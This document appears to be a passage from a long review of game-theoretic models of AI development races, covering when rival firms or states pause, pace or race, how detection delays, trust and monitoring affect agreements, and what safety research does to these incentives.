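| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states pause, so it has little to gain from racing. The laggard wins the other 12%, but racing while the leader pauses raises its chance to 38%. It also has less to lose from a catastrophe because it would probably lose the race anyway.

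A leader's restraint doesn't always encourage the laggard to gamble, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyzes when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe. In its analysis, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up.

A modest lead can remove the need for trust. When C is 5, two evenly matched states might end up either racing or pausing, depending on what each expects the other to do. With a gap of 0.1, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard, knowing this, pauses too. Assurances between rivals therefore matter most when the race is close.

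A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, perhaps because the winner shares the benefits, the boundaries for level states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty also makes pausing easier. If W stays at 1 and σ doubles to 0.2, the boundaries fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because a lone racer then wins only 68% of the time.

If progress instead makes the path to superintelligence clearer and σ falls to 0.05, the boundaries become 2.2 and 53. A state would then almost never pause alone, but a mutual pause would still be stable at a fairly modest C. For level states with W at 1, the lower boundary never rises above about 2.3, however small σ becomes. A decisive race therefore mainly makes a joint pause more dependent on trust, rather than impossible.

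### What the case for a moratorium rests on

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests once C is high enough. This follows from their assumptions, but C is a free parameter that they don't estimate, so they haven't shown that it is that high. They argue that the perceived value of C is rising, citing expert statements, new government safety institutes and opinion polls. This evidence shows that people have become more worried, but not whether a government thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as defeat or ten times worse.

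A high C also helps only because pausing removes the danger, which it doesn't do in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

The 15% risk is an assumption too. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But those researchers were forecasting how AI will turn out, not how much danger racing adds compared with pausing. Roussel and colleagues also use the 15% to set how much faster a racing state moves, though danger and speed may not be linked this way in reality. For level states, the boundaries are 2.9 and 5.2 if both figures are 5%, and 0.6 and 21 if both are 30%. Higher figures therefore make a mutual pause easier to sustain but leave a state that pauses alone further behind.

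Limiting states to a yes-or-no choice affects whether a pause holds. At a C of 2, breaking a mutual pause to race outright would lower a state's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.45. But if the state could cut its safety level by one percentage point instead, its payoff would rise to 0.509. Among level states with a W of 1 and a σ of 0.1, C has to reach 4 before small violations like this stop raising a state's payoff. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a middle option, faster development with more attention to safety, and expect it to be rational in some circumstances. A pause might also break down because states choose this option.

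Their pause also differs somewhat from a moratorium. In the mathematical appendix, when both states pause, one still wins, builds superintelligence in perfect safety and loses nothing from the delay. Under a long halt, neither state would get superintelligence. Suppose such a halt is worth 0 to each state, the same as losing when W is 1, and a state that breaks it is certain to win. Each state would then gain by breaking it until C reaches about 5.7, compared with 1.6 in the original version. The 5.7 figure would be lower if states valued life without superintelligence more highly, but the model doesn't include that value.

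Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to want independent estimates of C and of the risk from racing, since the policy conclusion depends on them.

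### Weighing the danger against a head start

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with fewer moving parts. In their model, the country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If both work at a normal pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x, and both countries pay a shared cost of c. Accelerating alone therefore brings an advantage of

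(0.5 − x)(A − B)

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this advantage is greater than c, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, the advantage is 1.2. A shared cost of 1 then leaves them racing, while a cost of 2 makes restraint possible.

Acceleration can raise a country's chance of being first by at most 50 percentage points, so joint restraint is stable once the shared cost exceeds half the difference between A and B. The lower boundary of 2.3 in the model of Roussel and colleagues comes from the same comparison, since it is the point where the expected loss from racing equals half the winner's advantage. The two models treat luck and danger differently, so their agreement makes this a fairly dependable rule of thumb for evenly matched rivals. However, the rule only covers when restraint is stable, not whether the countries will trust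 each other enough to choose it.

In another version, each country commits to a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives, earning interim returns in every round. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R

where R is how much more a country earns per round under joint restraint than by accelerating alone.

Suppose the advantage from accelerating is again 1.2 and the shared cost is 0.5. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable if it earns at least about 0.08 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn 0.7 more. That seems unlikely for AI companies, since a faster developer usually has better products to sell before AGI arrives.

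With a shared cost of 2, the effect is reversed. Restraint now holds even if accelerating alone earns up to 0.09 more per round when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, or up to 0.8 more when it has a 50% chance. As AGI gets closer, interim profits matter less and the final prize and danger matter more. Faster progress therefore encourages restraint if the danger is greater than the advantage from a head start, and racing if it is smaller.

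Governments may also care about power relative to their rivals, even when everyone is getting richer. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a state's security is its own capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure with every advance its rival makes, and this pressure drives spending on safety down to the minimum. But under the same formula, states that pause together may give up little security. If ψ is 1 and both states advance by ten units, neither becomes more secure.

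### More firms and more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how companies in a race, which can involve more than two, divide their money and computing power between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

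Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Imagine five equal firms. Success is worth 10 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 5, and the chance of catastrophe is 70%. Even the firm that gets there first expects

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5

so all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm drops out and the others carry on, it still faces the catastrophe and expects −3.5. By staying in, it keeps a one-in-five chance of the prize and expects −2.9. (This assumes that its departure would not make the race any safer.) UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, presents this as an explanation of why company leaders warn about AI while investing billions of dollars in it.

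Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe also depends on the critical size. Extra computing power can make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because firms don't have to sacrifice as much safety to keep up, but it increases the danger when there are many. A government that restricts computing power without reducing the number of firms could therefore do harm in a concentrated market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, or a cautious public project, can be better in some circumstances.

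Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. Competitors may deploy AI too early if being first brings an advantage, especially when their technologies are similar. They may also wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other's experiments without bearing the risk, so slow deployment isn't necessarily a sign that firms are cooperating.

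Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm may gain by committing to a slower and safer pace. If its rivals believe the commitment, they feel less pressure and slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. For the same reason, a selfish firm has grounds to support regulation that binds the whole industry. A promise that the firm can quietly break doesn't slow its rivals, because they would expect it to return to racing as soon as they slowed down.

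## Models in which rivals choose when to stop

If a firm permanently stops developing more advanced AI and its rival can see that it has, the rival doesn't have to rely on a promise. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how far technology advances when rivals can see and respond to each other's decisions to stop. They start from remarks by two AI company heads in Davos in January 2026, who said they would prefer a slowdown if their competitors joined it.

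In the model, two firms start with equally advanced technology and progress at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can end both firms' profits, with a hazard rate that depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

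### The stopping rule

Suppose a little more development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3%, with a 2% chance of losing them. The firm should continue, but at a 4% chance it should stop. In general, a firm stops once the percentage gain in profits from further development no longer exceeds the hazard rate (here, the chance of losing those profits). How heavily it discounts the future makes no difference, because discounting shrinks the possible gain and loss in the same proportion.

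The gain also depends on how advanced the rival's technology is. Fudenberg and Koh therefore calculate where two imaginary firms would stop, and show that the most advanced technology ends up between those two points.

The lower limit, or floor, is where a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never started. In a real race, the last firm still running has a rival that made some progress. The model assumes that a more advanced rival makes a firm's own progress more valuable, in proportion to its profits, so the last firm has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist. The two firms also cannot plan to stop together before the floor, because either would gain by continuing after the other had stopped.

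The upper limit, or ceiling, is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and always believed that the rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the gain from continuing because it expects to pull ahead, when its rival is advancing just as fast. It stops at the ceiling because the danger there outweighs even this overestimated gain.

If one firm stops there, the other sees this and stops at once, because its rival is now standing still. Each firm therefore knows that the other will follow if it stops, so neither goes any further. The argument also works with more than two firms, since the last one would stop, so the second-to-last can safely stop, and so on. But it requires every firm to see a stop immediately and to be sure that the others are rational.

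### A contest for market share

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profit is its share of a prize whose value grows with its own technology, at a rate of 0.3. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The share sensitivity, γ, measures how strongly shares depend on who is ahead. Each firm always gets half when γ is 0, while a firm one unit ahead gets 73% when γ is 1.

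For two level firms, the proportional gain from pulling ahead is 0.3 + γ/2. The ceiling is the time t at which the hazard rate catches up with it:

0.2 × e^(0.4t) = 0.3 + γ/2

The last column of the table adds up the hazard along the way.

| Case | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivalry over shares (γ = 0) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% |
| Share sensitivity of 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 78% |
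| The same, with the initial hazard doubled | 0.94 | 1.73 | 63% |
| The same, with hazard growth doubled instead | 1.22 | 1.73 | 53% |

Rivalry more than triples the ceiling, but the firms gain nothing because they remain level and each still ends with half the market. If they could make a binding commitment to stop together, they would stop at 1.01, whatever the share sensitivity.

Greater danger makes the firms stop sooner, as the optimistic argument about AI progress predicts. Doubling the initial hazard halves the ceiling, but the chance of disaster falls only from 78% to 63%, because each step is more dangerous.

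The example also shows how a race can change from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose γ is 1, the discount rate is 0.1, both firms have reached a level of 2, and stopping together there is worth 100 to each. If one firm stops alone, its rival continues to about 2.8, which is worth 115 to the rival and 43 to the firm that stopped. If both continue to the ceiling, each expects 67. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and being able to see the other firm stop doesn't solve it, because the rival's best response is to keep going. Past the ceiling, each firm prefers to stop if the other does, so the game becomes a stag hunt, and being able to see the other firm stop is enough for both to stop.

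Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times, both short of it. In the contest, when one particular firm is expected to stop first, the firms stop at different times if share sensitivity is about 1.8 or more. The first firm then gains by stopping early, because delaying would also keep its rival going for longer.

In another example, better technology lowers production costs. Firms in a larger market stop sooner because they already earn good margins and further cost cuts raise their profits by a smaller percentage. This fits the idea that a firm with a lot to lose is more cautious.

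### When a rival notices too late

AI developers can't immediately see when a rival has stopped. A firm that has stopped falls behind until its rival notices, and remains exposed to a disaster the rival might cause. If the delay in noticing is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with two firms that have already reached the point where both should stop. Each firm's profit grows at a yearly rate of 0.5 (α) from its own progress and shrinks at a yearly rate of 0.25 (β) from its rival's. The yearly hazard rate (λ) is 1, so a continuing race ends in disaster after a year on average, and the yearly discount rate (r) is 0.1. If both firms stop, the outcome is worth 10 times current yearly profit to each. Racing forever is worth 1.18 times, and a firm that stops while its rival never does gets only 0.74 times.

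Stopping first is worthwhile if the rival detects stops at a rate above

rα / (λ − α + β) = 1/15

which means an average delay of less than 15 years. This is an extremely lenient requirement. With a 15-year delay, the chance that the news arrives before the disaster is only one in 16, but stopping together is so much better than racing that a small chance of it is enough. Less patient firms need faster news. At a discount rate of 0.5, the longest tolerable delay is three years.

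A higher hazard makes slower detection tolerable, because it reduces the value of racing forever by more than it reduces the value of stopping first. A larger gain from progress has the opposite effect. If AI progress sped up so that α, β and λ all doubled, the limit would still be 15 years, but each month of delay would be twice as dangerous.

If detection is too slow, racing forever is one possible equilibrium, but the firms may also stop together. With faster detection, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. Each firm would still prefer the other to stop first, because a firm that keeps going until it sees its rival stop ends up slightly ahead. Both may therefore hold out for a while, which economists call a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast, the firms overshoot the ceiling on average by an amount at most roughly proportional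 to the detection delay. A firm gains little by outlasting a rival that would notice its stop within days.

### Three zones of trust

A firm may also worry that its rival will never stop, however dangerous the technology becomes. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", though a rival that thought the danger was small would behave the same way. In their model, trust is the probability each firm assigns to the other being rational.

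In the same example, with an average detection delay of two and a half years, there are three zones:

- **Low trust, below 8%.** Every equilibrium is a race to disaster. A rational firm expects that its rival would probably never follow, so it doesn't stop either.
- **Medium trust, between 8% and 21%.** Rational firms may stop together at once or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. Neither is willing to stop first.
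- **High trust, above 21%.** Stopping first is worthwhile if a rational rival would otherwise keep going. The chance that two rational firms race forever is limited, and shrinks as trust grows. At a trust of 50%, it is at most 7%.

These percentages are low, and the tolerable delay was long, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. But trust can be high enough to make a selfish firm stop and still be much too low to prevent a catastrophe. If each firm correctly believes that its rival is 21% likely to be rational, the chance that both are rational is only about 4%, and a single crazy firm is enough to cause the disaster. Even if rational firms always stopped immediately, each would have to be about 90% likely to be rational to bring the chance of disaster down to 20%.

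### How faster detection can do harm

Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped helps when one firm is supposed to stop first and the other to follow, because the first firm spends less time stopped while its rival continues. It can hurt when both are supposed to stop at the same moment. Each firm may then be tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster detection strengthens this temptation because the proof arrives sooner and waiting for it is less dangerous.

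In the example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that the other is rational. Its expected payoffs, in multiples of current yearly profit, are then:

| Choice | Delay of 2.5 years | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now, if a rational rival also stops now | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Wait for proof, if a rational rival stops now | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Stop first, if a rational rival follows on seeing it | 0.92 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
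| Race forever, if the rival does too | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

If proof that a rival has stopped takes two and a half years to arrive, stopping together is slightly better for each firm than waiting for the proof, so an early joint stop can hold. If it takes one year, waiting is better. But if both firms wait, neither ever sees the proof, and stopping first is still worse than racing, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes six months, stopping first is better than racing, so one firm can stop first and the other can follow.

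The recovery is only partial, though. If detection takes six months, the model's upper bound on how often two rational firms race forever is 90%. Even with instant detection, the bound is 30%. The firms can do better if they agree on which of them goes first, which direct talks or an outside mediator might settle.

This danger differs from the one Emery-Xu and colleagues find in races where rivals know each other's capabilities. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm knows how advanced both are if they keep going, but not whether the other has stopped. An inspector could in principle confirm that a company had ended its large training runs without revealing how good its AI is. An agreement could therefore make it easier to see that a rival has stopped without making it easier to see that a race is close.

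### Waiting until a technology is safer

In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping ends the danger, but the firms learn nothing from it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, rivals instead have reason to hold back because they may learn to use the technology safely.

In this model, two states race to deploy a technology, and each has one of three levels of knowledge about it. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. It then has some chance of moving up a level. At the third level, it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. Until then, a more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to harm both states. Enmity again measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster.

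In this model, safety research can make the world more dangerous. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, one state is at the second level and the other is at the first. If deploying the most powerful version carries a 21% chance of disaster, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait and deploy a weaker version if the laggard catches up. The overall chance of disaster is then about 4%. If research lowers the risk of the most powerful version to 16%, both states deploy it at once, and the overall chance rises to about 17%. Even if research lowered that risk to 6%, the states would be in more danger than when it was 21% and they waited.

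The comparison uses the safest equilibrium in each case, so it assumes that the states can coordinate on waiting. When enmity is higher, states are more likely to be deploying their most powerful versions already, which makes safety research more likely to help. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to outweigh the extra risks that rivals take in response. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries had avoided fielding for fear of disastrous mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability might persuade governments to use them while they were still dangerous. This matters for AI because sharing safety research is usually considered the easiest way for rivals to collaborate.

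A state that is behind will gamble on deploying early if it badly wants to avoid losing and its cruder technology has a good chance of working. The leader may then deploy early as well, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version that it understands better. In other models, by contrast, rivals take the greatest risks when they are level. But if the laggard would otherwise have waited, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

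### If the danger outlasts the race

The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* depends on the assumption that the danger ends when development stops. This is reasonable if the main fear is that developers lose control of a new, more powerful system. It is less reasonable for misuse, because criminals can keep using an existing model after its developer stops building better ones.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains at its highest level after both firms stop. A firm then compares the gain from continuing with

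λ′ / (r + λ)

where λ′ is how fast the hazard rate is rising. A severe but constant danger no longer stops anyone, because stopping doesn't reduce it. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology even prolongs the race, since firms that are likely to lose everything anyway have less to protect. In the market-share contest with a γ of 1, the expression never reaches 0.4, while the neck-and-neck gain is 0.8, so the ceiling disappears. This is a serious problem for the hope that growing danger will make rivals cautious. They have to believe that stopping would actually make them safer.

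The ceiling on the technology also changes if each active firm adds to the hazard, rather than only the leader. A firm that stops then makes it safer for its rival to continue. If a lone firm created half the hazard of two, the ceiling would rise from 3.47 to 5.20.

Other simplifying assumptions also matter: the two firms are evenly matched, know exactly how dangerous the technology is, and can only run at full speed or stop for good. If a firm could resume development later, the ceiling would no longer hold. Rivals might race past it, or they might stop much earlier and keep each other stopped by threatening to resume.

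## Models in which rivals can slow down and speed up again

An AI company that pauses keeps its data centres, staff and code, so it can usually start again. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a stop was permanent. Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets two firms change speed at any moment. Being able to restart makes a pause less trustworthy, but it also lets each firm punish a rival that breaks an agreement.

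### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. Safety, which covers alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while the frontier is at or below this safety threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate that depends on how far the frontier is ahead of safety, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. During a pause, the hazard continues until safety catches up.

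Before any disaster, firm i earns profit at a rate of

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. Racing raises a firm's profit at a rate of α and lowers its rival's at a rate of β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance, if nothing goes wrong.

Pacing means that both firms move along the threshold at speed g, which creates no danger. If both race, the frontier advances faster than safety, and in the example below a disaster is certain to happen eventually.

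### Three ranges of danger

A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth if its rival keeps racing. If the rival slows down too, the firm avoids some of the harm from competition and gives up only (1 − g)(α − β). In return it escapes the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two costs separate three ranges:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β)**, the danger doesn't justify slowing down even if both firms do it. Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
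- **Between the two cutoffs**, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above (1 − g)α**, pacing is an equilibrium. Racing by everyone in all circumstances no longer is, because a firm with a lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, the discount rate r is 3, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. Under permanent pacing, profits grow at a rate of 0.5, so a firm is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times its current rate of profit. If both firms race, profits grow at a rate of 1 but may end at any time, so each firm is worth 1/(2 + hazard) times its current rate of profit.

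| Hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | pacing, but not racing by all |

The unit of time is arbitrary. If firms discount the future at 30% a year, one unit is ten years, and a hazard of 0.7 means 7% a year.

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer racing and would turn down even a perfectly enforceable agreement to pace, so they have no coordination problem. At 0.7, both prefer pacing but may still end up racing.

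In the full model, the hazard can rise with the frontier's distance from safety. When it does, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising one. For example, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by 6.4 per unit of distance has the same effect on the cutoffs as a constant hazard of 0.9.

### When one firm is ahead

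In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. Its racing adds no danger, because danger depends only on the frontier, and going slower would make the leader less willing to wait for it. The leader decides whether to let the follower catch up. If it does, both firms then pace together.

Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold and ahead by G. In the example, waiting for the follower is worth

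1/3 + (1/15) × e^(−6G)

times the leader's current rate of profit. At a hazard of 0.7, racing is worth 0.370, so the leader waits only if G is below about 0.1. A lead of that size means earning a third more than the follower. At a hazard of 0.9, the leader waits even if it earns 2.4 times as much, and from 1 upward it waits whatever its lead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a large lead made the leader more willing to pause, because it would probably still win. Here a leader that slows down loses its lead for good.

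The leader's decision also depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. With a hazard of 0.7 and a lead of 0.05, slowing down is worth 0.383 to the leader if the follower then starts pacing too. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing without its lead, and slowing down is worth only 0.361, less than the 0.370 from racing from the start. One firm's slowdown can therefore fail even though both firms would prefer pacing. Slowing down is worthwhile for the leader only if it thinks the follower is at least 44% likely to join in.

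A failed attempt lowers this leader's value by less than 3%. That supports the kind of pause that *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends, in which a company stops training more capable models but resumes if nobody follows. But if the firms are level and the rival keeps racing, a firm that slows down alone doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival sets the frontier.

Firms may also be unable to pace if they start too late. When the frontier is already above the threshold, they have to pause and bear the hazard until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.7, two level firms do this only if it takes less than 0.07 units of time, or about eight months at a discount rate of 30% a year. Otherwise they race forever. The longest wait they accept rises with the hazard, to a peak of about 0.34 units at a hazard of about 5. It then falls, because firms that expect to be ruined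 while they wait gain little from it.

### Racing as a punishment

In the equilibria so far, the firms' choices depend only on their current positions. Firms can also respond to what a rival has done in the past. In a strategy called a grim trigger, both firms pace until one departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever.

At a hazard of 0.7, a firm that openly breaks the agreement gets 0.370 instead of 0.4. The threat of racing forever is credible here because neither firm gains by slowing down alone while the other races. At a hazard of 0.3, the threat doesn't deter a firm from breaking the agreement, because racing forever is better for it than the agreement. Above 1, the threat is no longer credible, but firms can sustain pacing without it.

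Fudenberg and Koh show that the grim trigger also works for many other profit functions, as long as the hazard is at or below the upper cutoff. In these cases, pacing must be worth at least as much as racing at every capability level the firms will reach, not just today's. If a large prize would make racing worth more at some later stage, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.

Real companies may find such a trigger hard to use. Irving argues that a conditional pause requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies tend not to do. A grim trigger also lets one false alarm start a permanent race.

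Cooperation between firms doesn't always make the public safer, either. If firms are patient enough that r plus the hazard is below α, they can sometimes do better than pacing by taking turns. One firm races past the safety threshold while the other waits, and then they swap. Both earn more than they would from pacing, and everyone else bears the extra danger. (The firms in the example are too impatient for this.)

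### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Suppose these models stay hidden for a time L, and bring in profit and create danger only once the firm deploys them. A firm can then race for time L before its rival notices.

From the moment its extra progress reaches the market, the firm's profits grow at a rate of α − βg, or 1.5. This lasts for another L units of time, because the rival has only just noticed and its response takes equally long to reach the market. At a hazard of 0.7, expected discounted profit therefore shrinks at a rate of 3 + 0.7 − 1.5 = 2.2. Once both firms' faster progress is on the market, it shrinks at 2.7. Cheating is worth

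(1 − e^(−2.2L))/2.2 + e^(−2.2L)/2.7

Cheating is worth 0.370 if the rival notices at once and 0.455 if it never does. It is worth 0.4, the same as pacing, when the lag L before the rival notices is about 0.20. If the lag is longer, the firms can't sustain pacing. This limit on the lag is 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. At hazards of 1 or more there is no limit, because cheating is no better than pacing even if the rival never finds out. But both firms racing also remains an equilibrium at every hazard in this version of the model.

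Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators such as METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. Inspection from a distance probably wouldn't be enough because, as the New Indian Express opinion piece *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

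But hidden models can do harm before deployment. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, about 95% of the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident ran on an internal OpenAI research model. This could make cheating less attractive, because a cheating firm faces the danger before it earns anything extra. If the hazard in the example started as soon as a firm built its secret model, racing in secret at a hazard of 0.7 would be worse than pacing, whatever the lag. The danger deters only firms that recognize how dangerous their internal models are.

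A delay that is tolerable at first may also become too long as computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months ahead of the other. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. In the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the follower would need 8.6 months if it started cheating after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two.

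In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country caught cheating in time for its rival to respond gets 1.0, because the rival would rather restart than fall behind. A 32% chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to deter cheating. But as the time to respond shrinks, maintaining that chance takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These payoffs are assumptions, so the dates aren't forecasts, but the model gives a reason to tighten monitoring during a pause.

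### Safety research, patience and faster AI

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because a firm gives up less growth by staying safe. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing is then worth 0.455, so it is possible even at a hazard of 0.3.

This applies to research that moves the safety threshold forward. Research that only reduces the danger of being above the threshold has the opposite effect. For example, if g is 0.5 and such research lowers the hazard from 0.7 to 0.4, permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium. *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that modest safety advances carry the same risk.

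Faster safety research doesn't rule out a race, though. When the hazard is proportional to the distance above the safe level, a race becomes less dangerous as g approaches 1, because the frontier pulls away from the safe level more slowly. In the example, racing and pacing then both remain equilibria if the hazard rises by between 2 and 4 per unit of distance.

Patience helps pacing because the worst danger in a race comes later. If the discount rate is 5 instead of 3, that range becomes 4 to 8. A hazard that rises by 3 per unit of distance therefore permits pacing between the more patient firms (discount rate 3) but not between the less patient ones (discount rate 5). With a constant hazard, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

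Faster AI progress discourages pacing unless the hazard rises enough to offset it. Suppose the firms' top speed doubles while safety still advances at 0.5. Pacing then means giving up three times as much growth as before, so the cutoffs triple to 1.5 and 3. At a hazard of 0.7, racing is the only remaining outcome. If AI also doubles the speed of safety research, the cutoffs only double. Progress would therefore make cooperation easier only if the hazard more than tripled in the first case or more than doubled in the second.

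### More firms, and doubts about the danger

When more than two firms compete, a single firm that keeps racing can set the frontier and undo the restraint of all the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies how the number of rivals affects their pace. In the model, each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

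| Labs | Share spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan set the model up so that three labs would produce the figures in the second row. Those figures come from a scenario rather than from measurements, so the comparisons are more informative than the figures themselves. If only one of the three labs follows the common rule, the others slow down from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to do so. In Gan's model, however, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up if the prize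 is small compared with what every surviving lab earns anyway.

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that firms know the hazard exactly, but real estimates vary widely. Gan cites estimates of 75% for a takeoff at full speed, 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

Disagreement can start races, but uncertainty can also favour racing when both firms have the same beliefs. At a known hazard of 0.6, racing is worth 0.385, less than pacing. If the hazard is instead equally likely to be 0 or 1.2, the average hazard is the same, but racing is worth 0.406 on average, more than pacing. The firms prefer racing because the many years of extra profit they earn if the hazard is 0 outweigh what they lose if it is 1.2.

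Firms also cannot be sure where the safety threshold lies. If pacing itself carried a hazard of 0.3, the lower cutoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, because only the extra danger from racing deters a firm.

### What a disaster costs, and who pays for safety

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only lost profits, and counting other losses can change the cutoffs substantially. If a disaster would be twice as bad for a firm as losing its entire value, for example because its leaders fear for their lives, the lower cutoff halves to 0.25. If the firm would keep half its value, the lower cutoff doubles to 1. Firms are therefore much less likely to hold back because of a danger they expect to survive.

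Racing also costs nothing extra in the model, but in reality it takes more chips, electricity and staff. At a hazard of 0.3, an extra cost of 8% of profits is enough to make racing no better than pacing. The rising cost of each new generation of AI could therefore encourage cooperation as much as a moderate rise in the danger would.

The model is probably too optimistic because it assumes that safety advances by itself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety research requires spending upfront and that much of the benefit goes to others, so firms probably do too little of it. If g falls from 0.5 to 0.3 because each firm waits for the other to pay, the cutoffs rise to 0.7 and 1.4. Public grants could make up the shortfall. Another possibility is to require AI firms to buy insurance from a mutual insurer they own, which would in effect make them fund safety research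 together.

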